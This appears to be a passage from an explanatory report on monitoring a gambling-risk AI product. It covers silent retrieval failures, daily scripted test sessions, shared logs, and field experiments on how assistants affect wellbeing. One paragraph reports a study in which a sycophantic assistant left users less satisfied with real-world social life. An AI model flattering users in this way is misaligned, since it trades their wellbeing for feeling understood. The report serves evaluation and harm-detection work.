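A system that passes every test before release can still fail afterwards. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, analysed 150 production incidents from open-source projects and companies. In one, a retrieval system's F1 score, a measure of output quality, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days, during which every component's health check passed. Rebuilding the search index had changed the scaling of its embeddings, which shifted the similarity scores. The retriever then passed many irrelevant documents to the language model, which wrote confident wrong answers from them.

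The rent-money product could fail in the same way. Suppose an update changes the retriever's label for gambling pages from "gambling" to "category 7". The retriever still passes its own tests, and the language model still follows the labels it was tested with, but the model doesn't recognise the new label.

Paul and Nandy report that typed interfaces, which fix the format of the data that components exchange, reduced failures at the boundaries between components by 92%. They also report that validators that check the meaning of that data caught 81% of silent degradation there. A typed interface would reject "category 7", but it would not have detected the rescaled embeddings if they were still lists of numbers of the right length.

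Their conclusion that such systems fail between components and not within them is too strong, since their own categories include failures of retrieval and of generation. A collection of incidents also can't show how common each kind of failure is, and these incidents concern reliability more than harm to users. But the 11-day case is good evidence that a team can't rely on separate health checks for each component.

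To catch such faults sooner, the team can run scripted at-risk accounts through the live product every day. If an update raised the breach rate from 0.5% to 5%, a team running 60 independent test sessions a day, with an alarm at two breaches in a day, would have an 81% chance of detecting the change on the first day. At the normal rate, there would be a false alarm about once every 27 days.

When an alarm goes off, the team needs a joint log to trace the cause. Each session should have one identifier that every component records, along with:

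- the version of each component and of the product list
- whether the flag was present, and which components received it
- the memories and pages that reached the language model, with their labels
- the reply, the advertisement and any tap

The components should log events under a shared identifier. Without one, the recommender team can see that a betting ad appeared and the memory team can see that it sent a flag, but nobody can tell that both happened in the same session. These logs are sensitive, so they should contain the flag but not what the user disclosed, and only the people investigating breaches should be able to link them. The company has to keep them for at least 90 days to count repeated breaches per person.

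The team also has to retest after every update, including a supplier's update to the rented language model. The team can start with the mapped combinations that involve the changed component, then repeat the covering array. The 299 clean sessions apply only to the version that produced them, so if the language model changes, the team needs a new set before it can make the same statement again.

### Asking users and removing a component

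The constraint's six-monthly survey should ask about life outside the product, because people can like an assistant without benefiting from it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic assistant when given a choice, because it made them feel most understood. After three weeks of using one, people reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

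One question about wellbeing is not enough, because some aspects can improve while others do not. In a six-week trial of a wellbeing app, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found improvements in positive feelings and loneliness but none in negative feelings. Researchers can use established questionnaires for loneliness and emotional dependence, as OpenAI and MIT did in the trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The rent-money product would need its own questions about betting losses and missed payments.

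Surveys alone can't show what caused a change, since people who use an assistant heavily may already differ from those who don't. The company can find out by removing a component for a random group and comparing that group with everyone else. Four field experiments have randomised something similar and measured wellbeing:

- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, switched a chatbot's access to earlier conversations on or off.
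- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, replaced the ranking of social media feeds with one of five alternatives.
- Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments.

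They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. A change of 0.10 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower, and 0.16 SD lower two weeks later; no effect on emotional state |
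| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | None detected; reported experiences of social media 0.038 SD worse |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 664 | 6 weeks | Anxiety and depression symptoms 0.15 SD worse |

The memory result is the most relevant to the rent-money product. It fits with the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, in which memory made no difference to how close 992 people felt to a chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot had memory, though this finding was exploratory. If it holds up, users give a product with memory more personal information to store, even when they feel no different.

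Neither trial shows that memory is safe for at-risk users. Suppose memory harmed 2% of participants by 0.5 SD, a large effect, and did not affect anyone else. The average would move by 0.01 SD, but the other comparisons of emotional health in the four-week trial had margins of error of about 0.05 SD. To detect such harm, the company would have to measure at-risk users as a separate group.

Removing an assistant can reveal an effect its users might not suspect. In the deactivation experiment, about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, yet participants met more people in person when they had to do without it. Because the experiment removed the whole assistant at once, it can't identify which component was responsible. Participants also knew which group they were in. Dropout was 26% in the control group and 14% in the deactivation group, although a reanalysis that allowed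 for this difference gave similar results.

The toxicity experiment suggests that a filter meant to protect users can harm them. Hiding hostile posts raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression by about 12 percentage points. The researchers think the filter also removed contact with people the users cared about, since loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding the same proportion of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts was not the cause.

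This is one study of 664 people. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, one of which pushed toxic posts down, and found no overall effect on wellbeing. Removing a betting ad is unlikely to make anyone lonely, but a rule that hid everything about gambling might, if it cut users off from a recovery forum. The company should therefore measure the effects of its safeguards as well as its products.

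Long studies lose participants. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. In the year-long study *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Someone who has just lost their rent money may be especially unlikely to reply, which would make the product look better than it is.

The six-monthly comparison of at-risk users with and without recommendations has too few participants even if everyone replies. The company stops recommending if gambling losses or new debts are more than two percentage points more common with recommendations. (Both groups keep their protection from betting ads.) Suppose all 2,000 at-risk users reply, 1,000 in each group, and 10% of the group without recommendations report a problem:

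| True increase caused by recommendations | Chance that the company stops them |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| 2 points | 50% |
| 4 points | 92% |

The check would usually catch a large harm but miss a two-point harm half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 3,800 people in each group, nearly four times as many as it has. It could combine several six-month periods or run the comparison jointly with other companies. Until it has enough data, a difference below two points is weak evidence that the recommendations are harmless.
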